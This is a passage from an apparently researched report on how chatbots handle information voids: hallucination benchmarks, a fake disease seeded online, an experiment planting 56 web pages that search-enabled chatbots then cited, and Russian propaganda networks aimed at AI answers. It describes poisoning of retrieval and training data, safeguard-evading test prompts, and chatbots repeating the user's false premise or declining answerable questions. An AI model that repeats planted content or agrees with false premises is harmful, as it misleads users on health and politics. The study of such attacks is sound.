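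The tests have also started to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15% in its overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Argon's results would raise its index score by guessing again only if the guess had at least an even chance of being right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, but so far it affects only a small part of the index. Another 10% comes from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests they criticised for giving no credit for "I don't know".

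Kalai and colleagues doubted that adding hallucination tests would help much while the main tests still rewarded guessing. The fall in OpenAI's rate and the low rates of Google's new models suggest that developers can make progress before most tests change. It is hard to tell whether the developers were responding to AA-Omniscience or to complaints from customers.

### The cost of declining too often

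A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. Two very small models have had some of the lowest rates, though neither would be much help to someone with a difficult question. MiniCPM5-1B, which is unlikely to have learned many obscure facts, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest on the current list, at 8%.

Argon is far more capable, but its caution may also reduce the number of questions it gets right. It got 50% of the older questions right, 5 points fewer than Google's previous large model and 13 fewer than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Perhaps it had learned fewer of the facts or withheld correct answers. AA-Omniscience cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records a declined question the same way whether or not the model could have answered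 it. Testers could find out by requiring Argon to answer every question it declined and counting how many it got right.

There is some direct evidence that cautious models withhold right answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which GPT-4o, when instructed to decline if evidence was missing, stopped hallucinating but also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. That is only a handful of questions, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate for current models.

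Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The table below shows the same four models' scores under different penalties for each wrong answer. A penalty of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and a penalty of 1 gives Artificial Analysis' net score.

| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
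| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Argon ranks last when wrong answers carry no penalty and first when each one cancels out nine right ones. At a penalty of 3, three of the models have nearly the same score. The Claude models might do better at the higher penalties if the instructions stated them, since a model told to be careful may decline to answer more often. This is one reason Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold.

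Carbon gives about ten more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, so about 80% of its additional answers are right. Opus 5.5 gives 17 more right answers than Argon but 15 more wrong ones, so someone who cannot check its additional answers can expect only slightly more than half of them to be right. Those answers would do no harm in a trivia quiz, but a person deciding whether to stop a medicine would be better off with "I don't know", provided they then ask a pharmacist rather than turn to a worse source.

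A chatbot that can search the web can often avoid guessing by looking up a fact it has not learned. This works well for a birthday in an obituary or a well-documented side effect. In a coverage gap, the search may find no good source, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading then rewards a guess just as it does without search.

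## An invented disease and 56 planted web pages

When a web-searching chatbot looks up a word that nobody has written about, it should answer that it found nothing. If someone then publishes a page about the word, that page is the only one the chatbot can find. Two groups of researchers created such information voids and filled them with harmless fictions to see what chatbots would repeat. Because the researchers had made everything up, they knew that any answer treating the fiction as fact was wrong, and they could usually trace it to their own pages.

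### An eye condition that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, noticed while teaching that few students knew where language models get their information. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast episode, that she invented a disease and left traces of it on the web as a demonstration. She called the disease bixonimania, and it supposedly causes sore eyes and pinkish eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Her team consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk of harm low.

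The team published two blog posts in March 2024, followed by two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. A close reader would have seen that the preprints were fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". A specialist would also have noticed that the "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and that some participants had skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

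But most of these clues are in the body of the paper. The abstract reports the dose of light, the length of the trial and the statistical significance in the usual way. Someone who read only the abstract would have seen the odd wavelengths and skin types, but not the made-up participants or the cartoon funding.

### The blog posts were enough

The order of events matters for understanding what went wrong.

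| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two blog posts appear on Medium, a site where anyone can publish |
| 13 April 2024 | Chatbots are already repeating the fiction |
| 15 April 2024 | The team submits the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears online |
| November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the second preprint |
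| March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Two blog posts were apparently enough to produce the chatbots' first answers about bixonimania, which came 13 days before the first fake preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), was online. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that this surprised her, because she had thought the blogs contained too few mentions to have any effect and that some filter would keep the preprints out.

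She attributes the result mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages on which many language models are trained. Training data is unlikely to explain the first answers, since companies usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Web search is a better explanation. Microsoft's Copilot, one of the chatbots, was part of the search engine Bing, and a search for "bixonimania" in early April could have found little except the two posts. Later answers may also have drawn on training data.

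Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several April 2024 chatbot answers from journalist Chris Stokel-Walker's *Nature* report. Copilot answered that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". This could describe almost any rare disease, so the model may have just repeated the user's assumption that the condition existed. Google's Gemini answered that bixonimania "is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". That detail is specific to the fiction, which suggests that Gemini had found the planted text, unless the question itself mentioned blue light. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had the condition.

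These are examples, not counts. They prove that chatbots could repeat the fiction but not how often they did.

### Asking about the name or the symptoms

Some of the answers were replies to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. It would be more worrying if a chatbot brought up the condition when asked only about symptoms, because it would be introducing the term to someone who had not heard of it.

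That did happen, but only late in a conversation. Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids and asked what could be causing them. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out, mentioned long hours at a screen and said she was considering blue-light glasses. The chatbot then went through several other conditions before suggesting bixonimania. Few people with sore eyes would have supplied all those details in that order.

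Still, as in the earlier rare-disease example, people who had ruled out the common causes would have had the most reason to believe the answer, though that reasoning assumes the disease exists. An invented disease has no typical patients for them to compare themselves with, and it can sound plausible to anyone who has run out of better explanations.

By early 2026 the chatbots' answers were mixed, and rewording the question could change whether they treated the disease as real. After *Nature* published its report, several chatbots began to answer correctly. Better models may be part of the reason, but another part is that news coverage and an encyclopedia article now describe bixonimania as a hoax. The topic is therefore no longer an information void, and asking a chatbot about it today mostly tests whether it can find those sources.

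### An article by three dermatology researchers

The only people known to have been misled by bixonimania are medical researchers. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 real patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe dark circles reported 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this result, the researchers described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. The article passed peer review at the journal *Cureus*.

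The mistake takes up one sentence, and nothing else in the article depends on it, but it helps to explain how an information void can mislead experts. Banchhor and colleagues complain that journals had published only about 100 indexed articles on dark circles, while a web search for treatments returned 150 million results. With so few articles, a preprint linking eyelid colour to blue light would stand out, and its claim fitted what they had found. They may have come across it through a chatbot, search engine or database, and may have read no further than the abstract.

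Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she did not describe comparing answers from before and after the article appeared, and other things also changed in those months. The journal took 16 months to retract the article. The second preprint, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, was online for 23 months before the server withdrew it for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

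### False claims in a doctor's style

Other research suggests that the preprints' professional style may have helped them mislead AI models. Mahmud Omar, who studies medical uses of AI, told *Nature* that hallucination rates rise "when the text looks professional and written as a doctor writes", according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website. Omar and colleagues tested 20 language models on false medical claims for a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to a news summary quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, some leading models repeated false health information when it appeared in realistic medical language.

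That test differs from Osmanovic Thunström's because it is usually reasonable for a model to treat a doctor's hospital note as correct, whereas nobody vouches for a page that a chatbot finds on the web. But if models have learned to treat clinical style as a sign of reliability, anyone can exploit this by imitating the style, and in an information void there may be no second source to contradict a false claim. Style can't fully explain why the chatbots repeated bixonimania, since they had done so before there was a scientific paper to find.

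### One page for each of 56 claims

In October 2026, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi reported a larger experiment to measure how often planted pages affect AI answers. Two of them drafted 90 invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering the five types of data void that Golebiewski and boyd describe. The rest of the team rejected claims that could do harm or overlapped with existing material, leaving 56.

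One of these claims was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another redefined "heart balm actions", an old legal term for lawsuits over emotional harm, to refer to the emotional security of pregnant women. The researchers had ChatGPT write one web page about each claim, then put the pages on sites that were easy, moderately easy or hard for search engines to find.

A few weeks later, they asked three web-searching chatbots about every claim: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 56 × 3 × 3 = 504 responses. An exploit counted as a success if the response cited the planted page, used its content without a link, or listed it as a source without using it.

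Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56 claims. In 17 cases, it answered that the thing did not exist or that it could find no evidence of it. In the other six, it related the claim to something real, and three of those answers contained unsupported statements. ChatGPT therefore mostly handled the lack of information well, and its later mistakes came largely from the planted pages.

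After publication, the planted content appeared in 156 of the 504 responses (31%), and 144 of those cited the page. The largest difference came from how easily search engines could find the host site.

| Chatbot | Easy to find (20 pages) | Moderately easy (21 pages) | Hard to find (15 pages) | All 56 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
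| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

Without the 15 pages that were hard to find, the rate was 42.3%. The 31% figure therefore depends partly on how many pages of each kind the researchers chose to publish.

The average also doesn't show how many pages got through at least once. Of the 41 pages that were easy or moderately easy to find, 33 appeared in at least one of the nine responses about them. A page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine. A planted page can mislead many people without succeeding every time.

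Guerra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the chatbots on average across all the sites, and could rule out that any of them doubled or halved the odds of success compared with the average of the three. But Gemini repeated content from the easiest sites about twice as often as ChatGPT did, and content from the next group only a third as often. The two groups of sites carried different claims, so some of this may be chance. Still, the best chatbot for avoiding planted content may depend on which sites carry it.

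The kind of claim mattered too. Planted content appeared in 49% of responses to the ten claims tied to news events, but in 19% of responses to the eleven conspiracy claims, such as one about governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside. The researchers suggest that models may be more cautious when a question sounds like a conspiracy theory, though they did not test this. If they are right, models are more likely to repeat ordinary false claims than outrageous ones, which would put people who ask about doses and deadlines at greater risk.

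### Warnings and the tone of the question

A chatbot can cite a planted page and still serve the reader well if it adds that no other source supports the claim. Guerra and colleagues therefore looked for warnings in the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, leaving out seven others that only listed the page and so had no relevant text to check. They counted any nearby expression of doubt, such as "unverified" or a remark that mainstream outlets had not confirmed the claim. Only 40 of the 149 responses (26.8%) included one.

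The other 109 responses repeated the planted content without a warning. That is 22% of all 504 responses, or 30% if we leave out the pages that were hard to find. This share is more useful to a reader than the 31%, which includes answers that cast doubt on the planted page.

It also affects how to interpret the results on tone. Guerra and colleagues found that sceptical questions did not significantly reduce how often planted content appeared, and concluded that users had no reliable way to protect themselves. But sceptical questions made warnings significantly more likely. The last column of this table combines the two results, using the published counts.

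| Tone of the question | Planted content appeared | Warning, where cited or used | Repeated without a warning, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

About two-fifths fewer answers repeated the fiction without a warning when users sounded sceptical than when they sounded neutral (26 against 42). Expressing doubt takes no extra effort and looks more worthwhile than the researchers' main result suggests. It is still a weak precaution, since about one in seven answers to sceptical users repeated the fiction without a warning.

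Adding two phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions had the opposite effect, raising the success rate from 31% to 39%. Aslett and colleagues found a similar effect on Google, where people who pasted in a false story's headline got worse results. The rise here was smaller, perhaps because a chatbot writes its own search queries, but people who have just read a seller's page or a forum post are likely to use its words.

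Warnings may also not work as intended. This experiment did not test how people respond to the answers, but DeVerna and colleagues found that people became more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT was unsure about it. Some readers could take "not yet confirmed" to mean that confirmation is on the way.

### How much the experiment says about real voids

The 56 pages are good evidence that one planted page can change a chatbot's answer, because nobody else had published these fictions and no answer in the earlier check contained them. Whether the rate would be similar in ordinary use is much less certain.

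The experiment simulated users whom someone had already persuaded to look up the invented term or false claim, so the questions contained the term or took the claim for granted. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would probably never encounter a page about Ulvexa. On the other hand, only one page supported each claim. A real campaign could publish ten pages that appear to confirm one another, which might raise the success rate.

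The researchers also deliberately chose harmless claims and avoided actionable medical advice, so they did not test the cases in which caution matters most. A chatbot might be more careful with a page about a drug dose than with one about red aeroplanes. There was little sign of such caution with the health claims, since planted content about an invented gut treatment called "Microbiome Boost Therapy" appeared in five of nine responses.

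The groups were also uneven. The number of pages differed by type of site, and 46 pages had a set of features thought to attract chatbots, while only 10 did not. These features made no detectable difference, but with so few pages for comparison, the researchers could rule out only large effects. Differences between the individual claims accounted for more than a third of the variation that their model left unexplained, and the researchers could not say what those differences were.

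The lack of a comparison with well-covered subjects matters more for this report's hypothesis. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this omission and explain that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic the same while changing the amount of reliable information about it. A claim about an acrylic-nail company, tied to the heavily reported Epstein files, appeared in one of nine responses, compared with 43 of 81 for the other claims tied to news events. This fits the idea that plentiful coverage crowds out planted pages, but a single odd claim can't establish it.

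The researchers also did not measure what a search engine would have shown the same user. A search for a phrase that exists on only one page will probably put that page at or near the top. If so, nearly everyone who searched for a findable claim would have seen the planted page, while the chatbots left it out of more than half of their responses. The results are compatible with the New York University experiment in which Perplexity misled people less than Google did. But a chatbot's answer may hide how little evidence there is, unlike a page of search results.

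Some of the 348 responses without planted content may also have been wrong. The researchers checked only for their own material, so they would have counted an answer containing something else the model had made up as a failed exploit. All three models are now older versions, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### AI-written pages as sources

People used to have to write the pages that filled an information void. ChatGPT wrote all 56 pages for the Abu Dhabi experiment, and the whole study cost $1,080. People can now publish plausible text on obscure subjects in bulk, without intending to deceive, and chatbots may then find and cite it.

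AI search tools already cite pages that appear to be AI-generated on well-covered subjects. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Most of the questions came from real users of other AI search tools. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

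The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems to include pages whose text the researchers could not extract. If the proportion of readable pages was the same among ChatGPT's pages as in the whole sample, its share would be about 10%. Health had the highest share of any subject, at 16.3% of all the pages cited.

The true share may be higher, because Pangram misses some AI text. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers compiled, but it classified 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written as human. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This correction is rough, since some of the 105 articles may have had human authors.

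An AI-written page can still be a good source. Some of the pages Pangram flagged were on sites run by the US government or the United Nations, and it may also flag a paper because a scientist used AI to improve the English. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so the 16% is not an error rate.

Where these pages came from is more relevant to information voids than how many there were. The 25 most-cited websites, such as Wikipedia and large scientific publishers, supplied almost a quarter of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The other AI-generated pages came from thousands of smaller sites, most of which the chatbots cited only once or twice. On a well-covered subject, a chatbot can draw on the large sites and use the small ones for detail. When the large sites don't cover a subject, AI-written pages could make up a larger share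 of the available sources. The audit did not include questions on such subjects, but repeating it with obscure questions could test this.

One of the sites with the most flagged pages was factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits it is not perfect. The chatbots cited 28 of its AI-generated pages. When a chatbot cites a page like this, the reader gets one model's summary of another model's answer, with a link that looks like independent support. In an information void, that original answer may have been a guess, and a person who asks a second chatbot for confirmation could get the same guess back with a citation.

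## Russian propaganda sites in chatbot answers

A Russian network of websites called Pravda publishes about 10,000 articles a day, and some of its false claims have turned up in chatbots' answers. Propaganda researchers disagree about why. Some think the network floods the web to change what AI models learn and repeat, which the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, calls "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for large language model). Others think chatbots draw on the network when someone asks about a claim that no reliable outlet has covered, which would make the underlying problem an information void.

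### A news network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network appeared in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and do no reporting of their own. By early 2025 the network had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

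Few people visit these sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the articles were probably meant for AI models. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by spreading Russian narratives.

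This evidence of intent is suggestive but indirect. NewsGuard does not report that Dougan runs the network, and there are more mundane reasons to publish millions of articles that few people read. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and an output of 3.6 million articles a year would help them do that.

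Some governments do pay for this kind of work, though. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. The Guardian reported that the aim was to make chatbots argue for Israel. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These payments don't show whether such campaigns work.

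### NewsGuard's figure of 33%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, using three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question, the "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. For example, six of the ten chatbots wrongly said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform.

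The widely repeated 33% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary users see misinformation. A third of the prompts came from someone trying to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for them. If those prompts had produced misinformation 60% of the time and the others 20%, the average would still have been 33%. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a warning to be careful.

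Alyukov and colleagues similarly object that NewsGuard did not release its full list of prompts or its coding scheme, chose obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and lumped together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last objection is only partly fair, because NewsGuard published short scoring rules that counted an answer as a debunk if it called the claim misinformation.

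The figure is also a poor measure of Pravda's own influence. Only 56 of the 450 responses linked to the network, and some of those debunked the false claim. About 151 responses repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them did so without a Pravda link. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, but if they repeated false claims at the average rate, they would account for only about 30 of the 95. The other responses may have drawn on the outlets that Pravda copies.

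When an answer linked to an article, the chatbot had probably found it through web search. One answer cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report, so the article was too recent to be in the model's training data. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) also connects the problem to search. In NewsGuard's monthly audits, the share of answers repeating false news claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, as chatbots began to search the web and stopped declining to answer.

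### An audit of 13 questions

Alyukov and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok-2 13 questions. Three "general" questions were about famous claims that mainstream media had thoroughly debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five "specific" questions were about details that the researchers had found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other five came from NewsGuard's report.

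The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in both Manchester and Bern, repeating each question in four separate sessions per city to allow for random variation. Of the 416 responses, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of question | Questions | Responses | Responses citing Pravda | Questions with any Pravda citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
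| From NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 | 2 |
| Specific | 5 | 160 | 20 | 3 |

Four of the 34 responses used the Pravda links to support the false claim. The other 30 did not endorse it, but they often handled the source badly. Ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", ten called the claim unverified, and nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns. Only one warned that Pravda itself was known for disinformation.

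Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions, not only narrow ones. The most convincing evidence comes from two questions that differ by one word. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight responses when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, but never cited it when asked the same about Ukraine. Journalists had debunked the Ukraine story many times.

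Apart from that pair, the 416 responses provide less evidence than their number suggests. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations to Pravda sites and Grok-2 the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini supplied none. Repeating a question mostly produced the same result, so the finding depends on which five of the 13 questions led to a citation. If those five had been picked at random, there would have been about a 20% chance that they included none of the three general questions.

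The researchers also did not count the reliable pages available on each claim. They treated narrow questions as voids, which is reasonable for the laboratories in Armenia but less so for the claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, which NewsGuard lists among several "widely debunked" narratives. All six of Grok-2's Pravda citations came from the effigy question. By contrast, two of the narrow questions, including one about NATO generals supposedly killed by a missile in the city of Sumy, led to no Pravda citations from any chatbot.

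Two features of the audit's design probably affected the rates. Every prompt asked for a list of sources with links, which may have pushed chatbots to cite something even when they had found nothing good. The audit also took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report publicly explained why several of these claims were false. By then the report may have filled some of the voids, and the companies had had time to fix the answers. In an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts, described in a University of Technology Sydney commentary that November (UTS, 2025), the chatbots dismissed both claims and linked to fact-checkers.

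### What a model may have absorbed in training

More basically, the audit is only weak evidence about what chatbots learned in training, though it is reasonable evidence about what they find when they search. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. A model that had absorbed Russian propaganda in training would repeat the claim without linking to a source, but so would a model that guessed "yes" because the question sounded plausible. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that guessing was the main cause, since several chatbots supported the same claims and none invented links. But chatbots trained on the same web pages would also tend to make the same mistakes.

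Pravda's material could plausibly get into training data through Wikipedia, which most language models train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites. At least one developer has acted on this risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data.

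Ordinary state media may matter more than Pravda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of the web text used to train language models comes from state media. The share was substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. A *Nature* study summarised by NPR found that models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because of the government's control over Chinese media. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. A large volume of one-sided text can therefore probably shape a model when it makes up much of the training data, but Pravda's 3.6 million articles a year are a tiny part of the English-language web.

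### Why both explanations can be true

Flooding and scarcity are largely compatible explanations, because a chatbot needs both a page to repeat, which the network supplies, and few competing pages, which the information void ensures. The Abu Dhabi researchers created both conditions when they planted pages about things they had invented.

McKenzie Sadeghi, a NewsGuard editor who co-wrote the March 2025 report, combines the two explanations in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). Sadeghi notes that chatbots do well on heavily reported events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. They did worse on Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish pilot who, according to Russian state media, had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Before the story spread, Sadeghi writes, the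 name had been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so anyone who looked it up would find mostly the propaganda. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact. The propagandists had created a void and filled it at the same time, much as happens with the strategic new terms that Golebiewski and boyd describe.

Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames voids, writing in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news that models can access. The dispute is therefore mainly over how much the network's intentions matter.

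Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. This is a weak argument, because copying everything takes little effort and covers the obscure topics too, so the network does not need to predict which questions other outlets will leave unanswered.

A campaign does not need millions of articles to succeed on a particular claim. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos, which took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Demos asked five models about the claims in English, French and German. In 16.6% of responses, the model endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it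 uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% it rejected or debunked the claims.

Some of these claims were grotesque. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited the group as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. A model's general knowledge evidently does not always stop it from repeating an implausible story. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Several of the other models were small or old.

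Information voids don't explain every citation of Russian sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots in five languages about the invasion of Ukraine, one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, and almost a fifth of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Such citations were more common when the question was slanted towards Russia, which suggests that the wording of a question can lead chatbots to these sites even when better sources exist. However, a chatbot may reasonably cite a Russian official to report what Russia claims.

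The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy, because blocking the Pravda sites would not be enough. Sadeghi writes that by NewsGuard's audit of May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing them but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. Blocking known propaganda sites would also miss pages elsewhere that support the same kind of narrative. *SWARM* (2026), a study of search results about Russian propaganda narratives, examined 251 supporting pages that a list of such sites had missed, and 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

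Sadeghi concludes that once a falsehood has saturated the web, AI will almost inevitably repeat it. NewsGuard has a financial interest in AI companies believing this, because it sells FAILSafe, a product that supplies them with debunks and lists of propaganda sites. NewsGuard's later test with NPR had more hopeful results.

### Chatbots against search engines in 2026

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They used one neutral and one leading question about each story, 30 in total. NewsGuard put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI, all with web access, and NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

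The chatbots debunked the story in about three quarters of cases. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise. The debunking rate in NewsGuard's 2025 report was 48%. Improvement seems likely, but the tests differ too much to measure it precisely because the new one had no malign prompts and covered fewer chatbots.

NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge the false story at all. Chatbots failed less often, even though NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. However, including Yandex may have raised the search engines' failure rate. The result agrees with the New York University experiment on Google and Perplexity.

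AI summaries above search results did worse. Overall, they debunked most of the stories but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed an overview for 27 of the 30 questions, although it seemed to withhold them for trending searches in December 2025. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. After NPR shared Bing's failures with Microsoft, those searches stopped producing a summary.

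AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines listed them, so the choice of sources doesn't explain the chatbots' advantage. How a chatbot uses a source seems to matter more. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate audit, NewsGuard found that Copilot cited a fake news site run by Chinese state media employees for what appears to be the same petition.

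Some warnings came too late in the answer to be much use. Meta AI repeated a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

These stories were probably not complete voids, since NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each one and some had been circulating for months. But the test had no comparison group of well-covered stories. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, comes closer to measuring the effect of a void. According to NPR, the paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which supports both explanations.

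### Before and after a fact-check

If scarcity is part of the cause, publishing one good page should improve the answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested this since February 2026 by asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about a claim just before it publishes an article on it, and again afterwards. Most of the claims concerned British politics or mislabelled pictures and videos, not Pravda's stories.

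In the first five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, with 33 entries from before publication, some covering several models, and six from afterwards. Five of the six later entries are errors that persisted. Unless Full Fact left some claims out of the second round, the errors in the other 28 earlier entries had disappeared. For example, every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window for a real one later got it right.

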